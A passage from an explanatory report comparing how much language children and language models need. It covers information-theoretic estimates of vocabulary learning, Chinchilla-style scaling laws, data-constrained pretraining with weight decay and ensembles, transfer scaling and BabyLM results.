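The total depends almost entirely on the estimate for meanings, which assumes 40,000 words, each placed in a 300-dimensional space at one bit per dimension. Researchers don't agree on what a meaning consists of, so this estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The grammar estimate is tiny partly because it counts only the information needed to group the words correctly in 111 textbook sentences.

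The number of words a learner needs depends on how much information each word carries. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* puts the average at 10.27 bits for more than 40,000 English books, ignoring context. A learner that used all of this information to learn the language would need 12.5 million bits ÷ 10.27 bits per word, or about 1.2 million words. The range of estimates gives 77,000 to 4 million words. By adulthood, a child hears 26 to 117 times the central figure of 1.2 million, so children retain only about 0.09 to 0.4 bits about their language per word heard.

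No learner could get down to 1.2 million words by listening to ordinary speech. Words are partly predictable from the words around them, so each one carries less information, and most of that information is about the speaker's message. A child who hears "Your aunt missed the train" learns far more about the aunt than about English. If a tenth of the information concerned the language, the minimum would be 12 million words, and a child's exposure would be only 2.6 to 12 times that.

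Several things could lower the minimum again. Children also get information from what they see, as when an adult says "accordion" while pointing at one. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that if a child already has 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to words, hearing one clearly named provides about 15 bits.

Prior knowledge matters even more. If those concepts were innate, learning which word goes with which concept would take 554,000 bits instead of 12 million. An adult learning Welsh is in a similar position because they already know most of the concepts from another language. Learning the forms of the words would take another 400,000 bits, for a total of about 950,000 bits, equivalent to 93,000 words of exposure. This estimate is optimistic because Welsh words don't match English ones exactly.

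Learners can also guess meanings from the parts of words. Brysbaert and colleagues found that the 42,000 words a 20-year-old knows belong to only 11,100 word families. Somebody who knows "flower" and "pot" can work out what "flowerpot" means. If each family counted as one item, the total would fall to about 3.5 million bits, or 340,000 words. But Mollica and Piantadosi leave out intonation, the conventions of conversation and knowledge of which words tend to go together, and including these would raise the total.

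### The ideal predictor

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Solomonoff proved a limit on this predictor's errors, which Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, set out. Take the difference between the predicted probability and the true one at each step, square it, and add up the squares over an endless text. The expected total is less than

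K × ln 2, plus a constant,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The learner therefore has a fixed budget of error, about 0.69 per bit of complexity, however long the text goes on. If K for English were 12.5 million, the budget would be about 8.7 million. Over the first billion predictions, the average squared error would be below 0.009, which corresponds to a typical error of 9 percentage points. The real K is probably larger, because predicting what people will say requires knowing about the world as well as the language.

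This guarantee applies to the total, so it doesn't measure how good any particular prediction will be. It also ignores the computation needed to make the predictions. The average runs over infinitely many programs, so no machine can finish calculating it, and every real learner has to approximate it.

A learner that only approximates the ideal can make much larger errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors whose overall loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount, η. In the worst case, total error grows in proportion to K + η × 2^K. Ignoring constant factors, an η of 0.001 bits adds about 1,000 to the error on a source with a K of 20, and about a billion when K is 40. But averaged over all sources, with simpler ones counting for more, the extra error is only proportional to η. The worst cases are sources to which the learner gave little weight in advance.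 For example, a learner trained mostly on English could be nearly ideal overall but far from ideal at Welsh.

### The room above human speed

These estimates suggest that a learner could reach an adult's vocabulary from ordinary speech with between a third and a thirtieth of the exposure people get. Doing it with a hundredth would require using almost all the information in every word. A thousandth looks impossible without much more guessing from word parts, because a thousandth of 142 million words is 142,000, and only about 10,000 English word forms are common enough to be likely to appear in a sample that small.

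Better materials could lower the minimum, since most of the words in ordinary speech are repeats of common ones. If all 60,000 words in Reisenauer and colleagues' model were equally common, a learner would need to hear about 940,000 words of speech, instead of 9 million, to encounter each at least once. A dictionary could cover them in 60,000 entries. But these reductions come from the input, so slow learners can benefit from them too.

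A tenfold improvement over people is therefore possible in principle, and it would be far larger than the twofold differences between diplomats in the classroom. Whether a learner ten times larger would achieve it is another matter. A minimum guarantees that returns flatten as a learner approaches it, but it doesn't determine how steep they are further away. Suppose that a learner of size 1 needs 100 million words, the minimum is 1 million, and the excess over the minimum shrinks as a power of size:

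| Size | Exposure needed, exponent 1 | Exposure needed, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 10 | 10.9 million | 50.6 million |
| 100 | 2.0 million | 25.9 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 million | 13.5 million |

With an exponent of 1, the first tenfold increase in size makes the learner 9.2 times faster, and the third makes it only 1.8 times faster. With an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase makes it about twice as fast. Both learners have the same minimum exposure, but the first has nearly linear returns until it gets close to that minimum, while the second has sublinear returns from the start. The fitted law for language models also has a floor, so its exponent has to come from experiments.

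Returns can even be superlinear when a learner needs far more exposure than the minimum. The learner in Holehouse and Blythe's model forgets, and it rules out a wrong meaning only when the evidence for the right one is ahead by a set margin. If its memories fade quickly compared with the time between encounters with a word, it keeps losing evidence before it can use it. With a margin of three, their formula for very forgetful learners implies that doubling the lifespan of a memory cuts the exposure needed to a quarter, an elasticity of 2. By their estimates of what children hear, the rarest of 60,000 words comes up every 32 to 145 days, and 18-month-olds remember a newly learned word for about ten weeks. A longer memory could therefore still help a child learn rare words considerably faster, but it would make almost no difference to a learner whose memories already last for decades.

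## How much less text does a larger model need?

Researchers can measure the returns to size by training the same kind of language model at many sizes and counting the tokens each one needs to reach a given loss. Compared with a model whose size suits the amount of text it learns from, a model ten times larger usually needs between a quarter and a half as much text to reach the same loss. According to the best-known fits, an infinitely large model would still need about an eighth as much.

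### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach any given loss. But when the amount of text stayed the same, each further increase in model size helped less. They concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text.

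Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, however much text they were measuring, so models measured partway through looked worse than they would have if the schedule had been set to end there.

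To test their result, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with about the same compute, but on only 300 billion tokens.

Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that neither more parameters nor more text can remove. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

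For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. For Chinchilla, they are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Gopher was so large relative to its training text that its limited size added little to its loss.

### The text saved at constant loss

The formula also shows how much text a larger model saves. Suppose a developer has chosen the best size for a fixed compute budget. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a model that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less text. The size term then shrinks by a% of its value, and the data term grows by b% of its value. At the best size these changes cancel out, since otherwise the developer could lower the loss by choosing a different size. Therefore

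a × size term = b × data term.

At the compute-optimal point, a model that is 1% larger needs 1% less text to reach the same loss, so the elasticity is exactly 1. This follows from the definition of "compute-optimal" rather than from a discovery about neural networks, so any smooth scaling law would give the same answer.

Now multiply the number of parameters by m. The size term falls to 1/m^a of its old value, and the data term can rise by the same amount without changing the loss. As a fraction of the old data term, that rise is (b/a) × (1 − 1/m^a). Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the text needed falls by a factor of

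[1 + (b/a) × (1 − 1/m^a)]^(1/b).

Making a model ten times larger divides the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.19, which cuts it by 54%. The data term can then rise by 0.28/0.34 of that percentage, or 44.7%, without changing the loss, so the larger model needs 3.7 times less text (1.447^(1/0.28)). For an infinitely large model, 1/m^a falls to zero and the factor becomes (1 + b/a)^(1/b), or 8.5.

The table starts from a compute-optimal model that needs 1 trillion tokens. The last column uses exponents from a later fit to the same experiments.

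| Parameters | Reduction in text, 2022 fit | Tokens needed, 2022 fit | Reduction in text, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |
| 2× | 1.8 | 566 billion | 1.7 |
| 10× | 3.7 | 267 billion | 3.5 |
| 100× | 6.0 | 167 billion | 5.3 |
| 1,000× | 7.3 | 137 billion | 6.3 |
| Infinite | 8.5 | 117 billion | 7.1 |

In the 2022 fit, the elasticity averages 0.57 over the first tenfold increase in size, 0.20 over the second and 0.09 over the third. Returns are therefore sublinear from the start and close to zero by the third increase. Saving text this way also takes more training compute, 2.7 times as much for the model ten times larger and 137 times as much for the one 1,000 times larger.

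Returns to size look much steeper if the first model is too small for its text. Developers often train small models for much longer than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the size term is several times larger than the data term, so more text would hardly help, while more parameters would help a lot. With the 2024 exponents, a model ten times larger would reach the same loss with about 44 times less text, an elasticity of 1.6. With the 2022 exponents, it would need about 20 times less. The formula is least reliable in this range, but these figures show how someone could measure steep returns to size just by starting with a model that was too small.

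### How much the answer depends on the fit

The 2024 fit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues. They recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of points on a published chart, and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. One reason was that the 2022 paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Hoffmann's team also confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The new exponents are 0.348 for size and 0.366 for data, which lower the limit from 8.5 to 7.1. Moving both exponents up or down together by one standard error gives limits between 6.4 and 8.0.

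The way researchers count parameters can matter more than that. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that using the alternative sizes barely changed the fit. They then added the same number of parameters to every model's count, or subtracted it, which is roughly what happens when researchers include or leave out the table of numbers that represents each token. The largest changes moved the size exponent as low as 0.20 and as high as 0.48. With a data exponent of 0.366, those values put the limit at 17 and 4.7, respectively.

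Hoffmann's formula also assumes that the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much text it has. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on hundreds of training runs and found that size and text help each other. They replaced the formula with

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k,

where k is another fitted number. With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's law, but on their two main sets of runs k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. The new formula was usually between one and a half and three times as accurate on runs left out of the fit, with the largest gains where a model was much too large or too small for its text. Those are the cases that matter here.

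The derivation above still works, because the loss stays constant whenever the sum inside the brackets does. These are the savings that each fit implies, starting from a compute-optimal model:

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | Reduction at 10× size | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Videau and colleagues, public runs, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 14 |
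| Videau and colleagues, public runs, k fitted | 0.32 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, k fitted | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The saving from a tenfold increase in model size varies by less than a factor of two, from 2.3 to 4.2. The limit varies fivefold because estimating it requires extending the curve far beyond any model in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues also used a formula in which size and text interact. Their exponents give a limit of only 2.25, starting from the point where a 1% larger model needs 1% less text.

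### Can size alone close the gap with people?

With the Chinchilla constants, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the text a model needs only about tenfold. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses this limit to argue that leading models don't need more text than any person could read just because they are too small. Such a model has about 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 100 trillion synapses in the human brain. Patel estimates that models need thousands to millions of times more text than people, and infers that "humans are on a different scaling curve altogether".

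For the brain comparison, the formula predicts a smaller reduction in text than Patel's tenfold limit. A twentyfold increase from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would reduce the text needed by a factor of 4.5 with the 2022 exponents, or 4.1 with the 2024 ones.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The limit is finite for any positive exponents, but it isn't always small. If both exponents were 0.1, an infinitely large model would need 1,024 times less text. The argument therefore depends on the measured exponents as well as the form of the law. The data exponents in the table are all at least 0.24, and none of those fits gives a saving close to a thousandfold.

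The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that Hoffmann's law describes models trained to make the best use of compute, so it doesn't show how little text a model could learn from if developers tried to save text instead. Until recently they had little reason to try, because text was plentiful and compute was scarce.

The details of the 2022 experiments support this objection. Hoffmann and colleagues treated every token as new, so D measured both how much text a model had and how many updates its parameters received. A model with a tenth of the text also got a tenth as much training. They attribute part of the data term to stopping after a limited number of updates. The law doesn't cover training on the same text more than once, which a developer with little text but plenty of compute can do.

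In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern asks how large models must be before further growth stops making them more efficient with text, and why nobody has found out. He proposes training models of perhaps 100 trillion parameters on small, varied collections of text, with strong measures to prevent memorisation. He calls the proposal speculative, and nobody has tried it near that size. But smaller experiments have tested whether training designed to need less text can beat the limit in Hoffmann's law.

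### Training to save text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. They began with two standard methods, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually raised the loss on new text because the models were memorising their training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss with these methods was 3.75.

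The remedy was stronger weight decay. This technique pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes memorising harder. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes through the text all tuned for each size, larger models did better again. The fitted curve was

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

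with N in billions of parameters.

The size exponent is three times the 0.34 in Hoffmann's law, so each doubling of the model removes about half of the remaining excess loss instead of a fifth. Loss therefore falls faster as the model grows, and gets close to its floor at a smaller size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters matched what the standard method could do with 2.09 times as much text. An infinitely large one would match 2.29 times as much, only about 10% more. For this method and this amount of text, then, the answer to Gwern's question is that greater size had nearly stopped helping by 7 parameters per token.

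In the same fits, loss falls from about 3.78 at 150 million parameters to 3.47 at 1.4 billion. Kim and colleagues also fitted how loss falls with the amount of text, and found exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96. On those figures, the smaller model would need about twice as much text to match the larger one. A ninefold increase in size therefore roughly halves the text needed, which is an elasticity of about 0.3. The 2022 and 2024 laws predict a 1.6- to 1.8-fold saving for the same increase, although Kim and colleagues' models were already far larger than compute-optimal for 200 million tokens.

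A larger saving came from ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each model learns somewhat different patterns because it starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method does with 3.75 times as much text. Extending the curves to infinitely many infinitely large models gives a loss of 3.17, which the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach.

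Extra copies of a learner can therefore reduce the amount of text needed, as long as they all train on the same text and pool what they learn. The final model doesn't have to be large either. Kim's team had an eight-model ensemble write new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly on the original text. Its loss was also below the limit for a single infinitely large model trained only on the original text. At least some of the apparent benefit of size therefore comes from using more compute on the same text.

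All these limits are extrapolations. Each single-model curve has three parameters fitted to only four model sizes, and the estimate for infinite ensembles builds one set of fitted curves on another. The savings of 2.09 and 3.75 times are more reliable, because Kim's team trained the models that achieved them.

The 5.17 also can't be compared directly with the limit of 8.5 from Hoffmann's law, which is relative to a compute-optimal model trained on its text once. Kim's baseline already got more out of its text through repetition and extra parameters, so the total saving over a compute-optimal model should be larger than 5.17.

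*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) confirmed and extended these results. It trained ordinary language models on 100 million tokens and found that strong weight decay cut their loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Strong weight decay also cut the loss of diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, from 3.60 to 3.48. The diffusion models' apparent advantage on scarce text therefore disappeared once both kinds of model were well tuned.

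Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token, while a compute-optimal model has one parameter for every 20 tokens. This tenfold reduction in text matches the one Patel calculated for an infinitely large model.

Time, as well as hardware, may limit further savings. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains faded quickly. Heavy weight decay and ensembles extend the gains, but training many separate models takes a lot of compute. *q0* (2026) reduces the compute needed by building its ensemble from snapshots of a model at different points in training. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studied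 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens, and found that reaching the best possible result could take an impractical number of updates. Updates have to run one after another, so adding processors only helps up to a point.

Gwern was right that Hoffmann's law doesn't set a minimum for how much text a model needs. Better training has reduced the amount needed across model sizes, and may reduce it further. But these experiments support Patel's narrower claim that greater size alone can't close the gap. With a fixed training method, the saving from size still levels off, and even the tenfold saving from all the changes combined is tiny compared with a gap of thousands of times.

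### New text for a model that can already read

All these models started from nothing, like a child learning a first language. A model can also have a head start, like an adult who takes up Welsh already knowing another language. Developers often pre-train a model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of new text.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much the head start is worth. They pre-trained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python, a programming language. They then worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this the effective data transferred, and when Python was scarce it followed

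effective data = k × (new data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38,

where k is a constant.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the effective data by 10^0.38, or 2.4. This is another sublinear return, but the exponent for extra Python is even smaller, so doubling the amount of Python raises the effective data by only 13%. Getting the same 2.4-fold gain from extra Python would take about 130 times as much, which Hernandez and colleagues round to 100.

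For example, their formula implies that a model with 100 million parameters that has seen 1 million characters of Python will do as well as if it had learned from about 250 million. For a model with a billion parameters that has seen the same amount, the equivalent is 600 million. The smaller model would need to see about 130 million characters to match that.

The elasticity, measured by the new text needed, is 0.38 ÷ 0.18, or about 2.1. By this report's definition of learning speed, this is a steep return to size, and the strongest evidence for one so far. It also fits the finding that, with a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pre-trained models kept improving.

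But the 130-fold saving leaves out the 24 billion characters of English text. If those count as exposure too, the larger model in the example saves only about 0.5% of the total. Leaving out the English makes sense for estimating how much Welsh an English speaker needs, but not for comparing models with newborn children.

The ratio also becomes less meaningful as the new material gets closer to the old. When half of the pre-training text was code in other programming languages, the exponent for size stayed at 0.38, but the exponent for new data fell to 0.096. Extra Python seems to have made little difference because the models already knew most of what it could teach them, whereas arbitrary Welsh words would be harder to anticipate. The resulting elasticity of about 4 therefore probably doesn't mean that a model ten times larger needs around 9,000 times less Python.

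The team measured transfer only to Python, using training settings designed for large collections of English text. No later work has directly updated the exponent for model size. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) varied the amount of pre-training and new data, but not the size of the model. It cites experiments with bilingual models in which using a larger model improved fine-tuning more than adding pre-training text did.

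Better training can also reduce how much new text a model needs. Kim and colleagues took a pre-trained model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the original settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31%. Smaller batches and repeated passes through the text raised the score to 36%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 41%. A single model trained with the original settings on all 73 billion tokens of the mathematical text scored 39%, so the ensemble did better with about 18 times less new text. About half of the ensemble's gain over the original settings on 4 billion tokens came from training each model better, and the rest came from averaging the models.

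## Why do children need so much less language than models do?

An average three-year-old has heard about 20 million words. Developers train leading language models on tens of trillions of tokens, roughly a million times as many. Much of that text teaches models things no child knows. A model trained on about as many words as a child hears learns common grammar almost as well as people do, but it does far worse than children on rare constructions and learns almost no general knowledge. Children probably do better because they already know a lot when they meet a new word, and because they keep getting better at learning.

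### Counting the words

Frank uses recordings of 42 children to estimate how much speech children hear. The recordings contain about 1,537 words an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 20 million by the third birthday. For older ages, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives rough bounds of 100,000 to 1 million words a month from the people around a child, and a keen reader adds about 10 million a year.

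According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The last column of the table uses 30 trillion.

| Learner | Words heard or read | Model's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old, average | 20 million | 1.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 500,000 |
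| 20-year-old who hears little and doesn't read | 24 million | 1.3 million |
| 20-year-old who hears a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 75,000 |

In 2023, Frank estimated that language models were trained on between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as children receive. The gap has since grown about tenfold because developers now use more text. The ratio therefore depends on how much text developers choose to use, which can be far more than a model needs for any one skill. Models also learn to do things that no three-year-old can, such as summarising a contract in Korean. To compare learning speeds, we need to know how much text a model needs to match a child at the same skill.

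### What a child's worth of text teaches a model

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. The main grammar test checks whether the model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", so guessing would score 50%.

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from the competition and related studies. The best model scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, while individual people score close to 90%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on this test as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. For common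 grammar, then, most of the gain comes from the first 100 million words, and the gap in data between children and models almost disappears. However, models usually read their text several times, whereas a child hears each conversation once.

Rare constructions are much harder for small language models. To turn "The boy who is crying is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, which requires knowing how the sentence is built. Small GPT-2 models barely beat guessing on questions like this, and increasing their training data from 10 million words to 50 million didn't help. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

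Models also need more text to learn general knowledge. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) trained models on transcripts of what 20 children heard at home, recorded by head-mounted cameras. The models' grammar improved steadily with more speech, but their scores on a test of everyday physical and social knowledge stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

These findings all concern English, but the competition's fourth round added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

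### Whether larger models made better use of it

In the third BabyLM round, entries that used more compute didn't score noticeably higher in the two text-only tracks. Entries differed in many other ways, however, so this is a weak test of size. *Baby Scale* offers a better one because it trained two sizes of each design on the same speech:

| Model | Parameters | Grammar score, average single family (142,000 tokens) | Grammar score, all families (2.8 million tokens) |
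|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39 million | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-BERT | 30 million | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-BERT | 119 million | 57.8% | 67.0% |

Larger models did little better than smaller ones when trained on one family's speech, but scored three or four percentage points higher when trained on all the families' speech. Judging by how quickly the smaller models improved with more speech, they would have needed two to seven times as much to catch up. The larger models had three to four times as many parameters, so the elasticity of equivalent training data with respect to parameters could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.7. Scores varied by around two points between repeated runs, so this experiment can't show whether the returns to size are sublinear.

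*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) compares how much speech models with 13.9 million and 91.6 million parameters needed before they predicted new speech better than a simple program that counts sequences of up to five words. After the training was tuned, both models overtook the program somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words, so the larger model needed at least half as much speech as the smaller one. A 6.6-fold increase in size therefore reduced the speech needed by at most a factor of two, an elasticity of no more than 0.37. That is clearly sublinear, although beating a program that counts word sequences is an easy test.

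The same study shows one reason why size might not help. Models trained on 100,000 words from one child's home predicted speech in that home better than speech in other homes. About 95% of the difference came from words missing from the training text, some of them probably names and household terms. A larger model can't deduce a neighbour's name that is missing from its training text, just as it can't deduce *llaeth*.

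### Children speed up and models don't

The earlier finding that children's returns to exposure are superlinear comes from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. Frank used five sets of these checklists, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. The children were 8 to 36 months old, and their parents filled out at least three checklists for each child.

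In Frank's model, each word is a bucket that fills a little whenever the child gains experience. The fitted exponents are all above 10, which means that later experience fills the bucket much faster than the same amount of early experience. Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. By 24 months the child has had a third more experience. With an exponent of 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance becomes 13%. With an exponent of 12, the odds rise 32-fold and the chance becomes 78%.

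The assumption that children learn the same amount each time they hear a word, whatever their age, fits the records badly. With an exponent of 1, the model could match children's progress only if the ages at which they learn these words ranged from 5 months to 21 years. In four other sets of recordings, the rate at which children heard speech stayed about the same between 8 and 36 months, so older toddlers don't simply hear more of it.

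For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked the probability the models gave each word, during a single training run and across 180 models trained on different amounts of text. The exponents clustered around 1 in both cases. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss, whether the doubling started from half a million words or many more.

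Frank cautions that parents' reports partly reflect how talkative a child is, and that the study fits a statistical model to existing records without changing what any child hears. Saying a word is also all-or-nothing, while a model's surprise at a word falls gradually. Suppose a child starts saying a word after hearing it 50 times, and every hearing counts equally. Random variation in the timing of 50 hearings mostly averages out, so the child's chance of saying the word jumps from low to high over a narrow range of ages. The jump is about as steep as an exponent of 12 implies, even though later hearings counted no more than earlier ones. Part of the contrast with GPT-2 may therefore come from how Frank measured the two.

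Separate evidence suggests that children get faster at learning words. Frank combined the ages at which children learn words with how often those words occur in speech to children, and estimated that children need to hear words they learn later far fewer times. It is more certain that this number falls than exactly what the exponent is.

These results measure returns to experience within one learner. The GPT-2 models were all the same size, so their exponents don't show whether larger models learn faster. What the acceleration in children implies about intelligence depends on its cause. With an exponent of 12, an hour of speech at 24 months adds about 24 times as much as an hour at 18 months. If better memory and faster processing caused all of that increase, the returns to ability would be very steep, because neither improves nearly 24-fold in six months. If the cause is knowledge of other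 words, the acceleration is a return to experience and isn't evidence about intelligence.

### What children know before they hear a word

Prior knowledge can make a learner look far more efficient. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders, platforms, spikes and a key. They removed clues that players normally rely on, for example by drawing meaningful objects as plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a character could stand on. Removing one kind of clue slowed people substantially, and hiding the main clues about objects together raised the time they took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20.

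Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned by trial and error, because it didn't rely on prior knowledge such as that ladders are for climbing. Prior knowledge therefore accounted for a factor of at least ten in people's advantage in this game. The players were adults, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of that knowledge was innate and how much was learned.

Language probably works similarly. A toddler who hears "cup" already knows that cups are solid objects that people drink from, and only has to learn the word for them. A new language model has to learn both the concept and the word from text. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a learner who already has the concepts needs about 22 times less information to learn word meanings.

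Some of children's advantage may be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out grammar from scratch, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. Several researchers have said that language models refute him. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models without such constraints still need more text than any child hears to master the constructions his argument concerns. Most BabyLM entries also tended to generalize from superficial features, such as whether "the" comes before "a", rather than from sentence structure. But Bazin and colleagues point out that these failures don't prove Chomsky right, since a better learning method might succeed without innate grammar.

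Patel argues that the genome is too small to be the equivalent of a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, enough for at most 750 megabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. In Patel's view, evolution found good learning methods and goals, and each child still has to learn the details. This argument is persuasive for general knowledge but much less so for grammar. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that grammar takes less than 100 bytes, so the genome has plenty of room for grammatical constraints.

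### Sight, hearing and conversation

Children see, touch and taste the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that, by adulthood, this sensory experience would be equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting it would shrink the gap with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens to between a hundredfold and a few thousandfold.

Most of this information comes through the eyes, yet blind children become fluent and use words like "look" and "see" sensibly, though they may start talking a little late. They would be at a huge disadvantage if the quantity of information were what mattered. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn to sign on much the same schedule as hearing children learn to speak. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English from words spelled into her hand, and wrote several books.

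These cases show that people can learn a language without sight or hearing, but they don't show that a learner could do it from text alone. Blind children can hold a cup while somebody names it, and Keller learned "water" with her hand under a pump. A little well-timed experience could be enough to connect words to things. Patel claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, which would make human learning look even more efficient. But Patel gives no count, and a deaf child in a signing family can watch conversations all day.

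Adding pictures hasn't helped small models so far. Charpentier and colleagues ran a track in which half the training text came with images. Its only entry averaged 49 on the language tasks, while the organisers' own models scored about 55 with images and up to 63 with text alone. The organisers think the ready-made image data they supplied may have held models back. Captions are also a poor substitute for a parent handing a child a cup. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announced a new competition on whether connecting language to other senses reduces the data a model needs.

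Children also get replies to what they say. Another BabyLM track imitated this by having a larger model correct a small one's text. A GPT-2 model trained this way averaged 54.1 on the language tasks, compared with 55.4 for the same design trained on ordinary text. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) likewise found that neither dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a small model communicate well. BabyLM (2026) has since merged the image and interaction tracks into the text ones.

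Evidence from children is mixed on how much conversation matters. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, a people in the Bolivian Amazon who rarely speak directly to young children. Tsimane children still learn to talk. But studies of English-speaking children found that speech addressed to a child helps much more than speech the child overhears. Conversation may speed up learning without being essential.

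### Growing up and learning to learn

The remaining explanations are about how the learner changes. A child's memory and processing speed improve with age, while a language model's design and size stay fixed throughout training. So maturation is a plausible cause of the acceleration Frank found, but nobody has isolated its effect.

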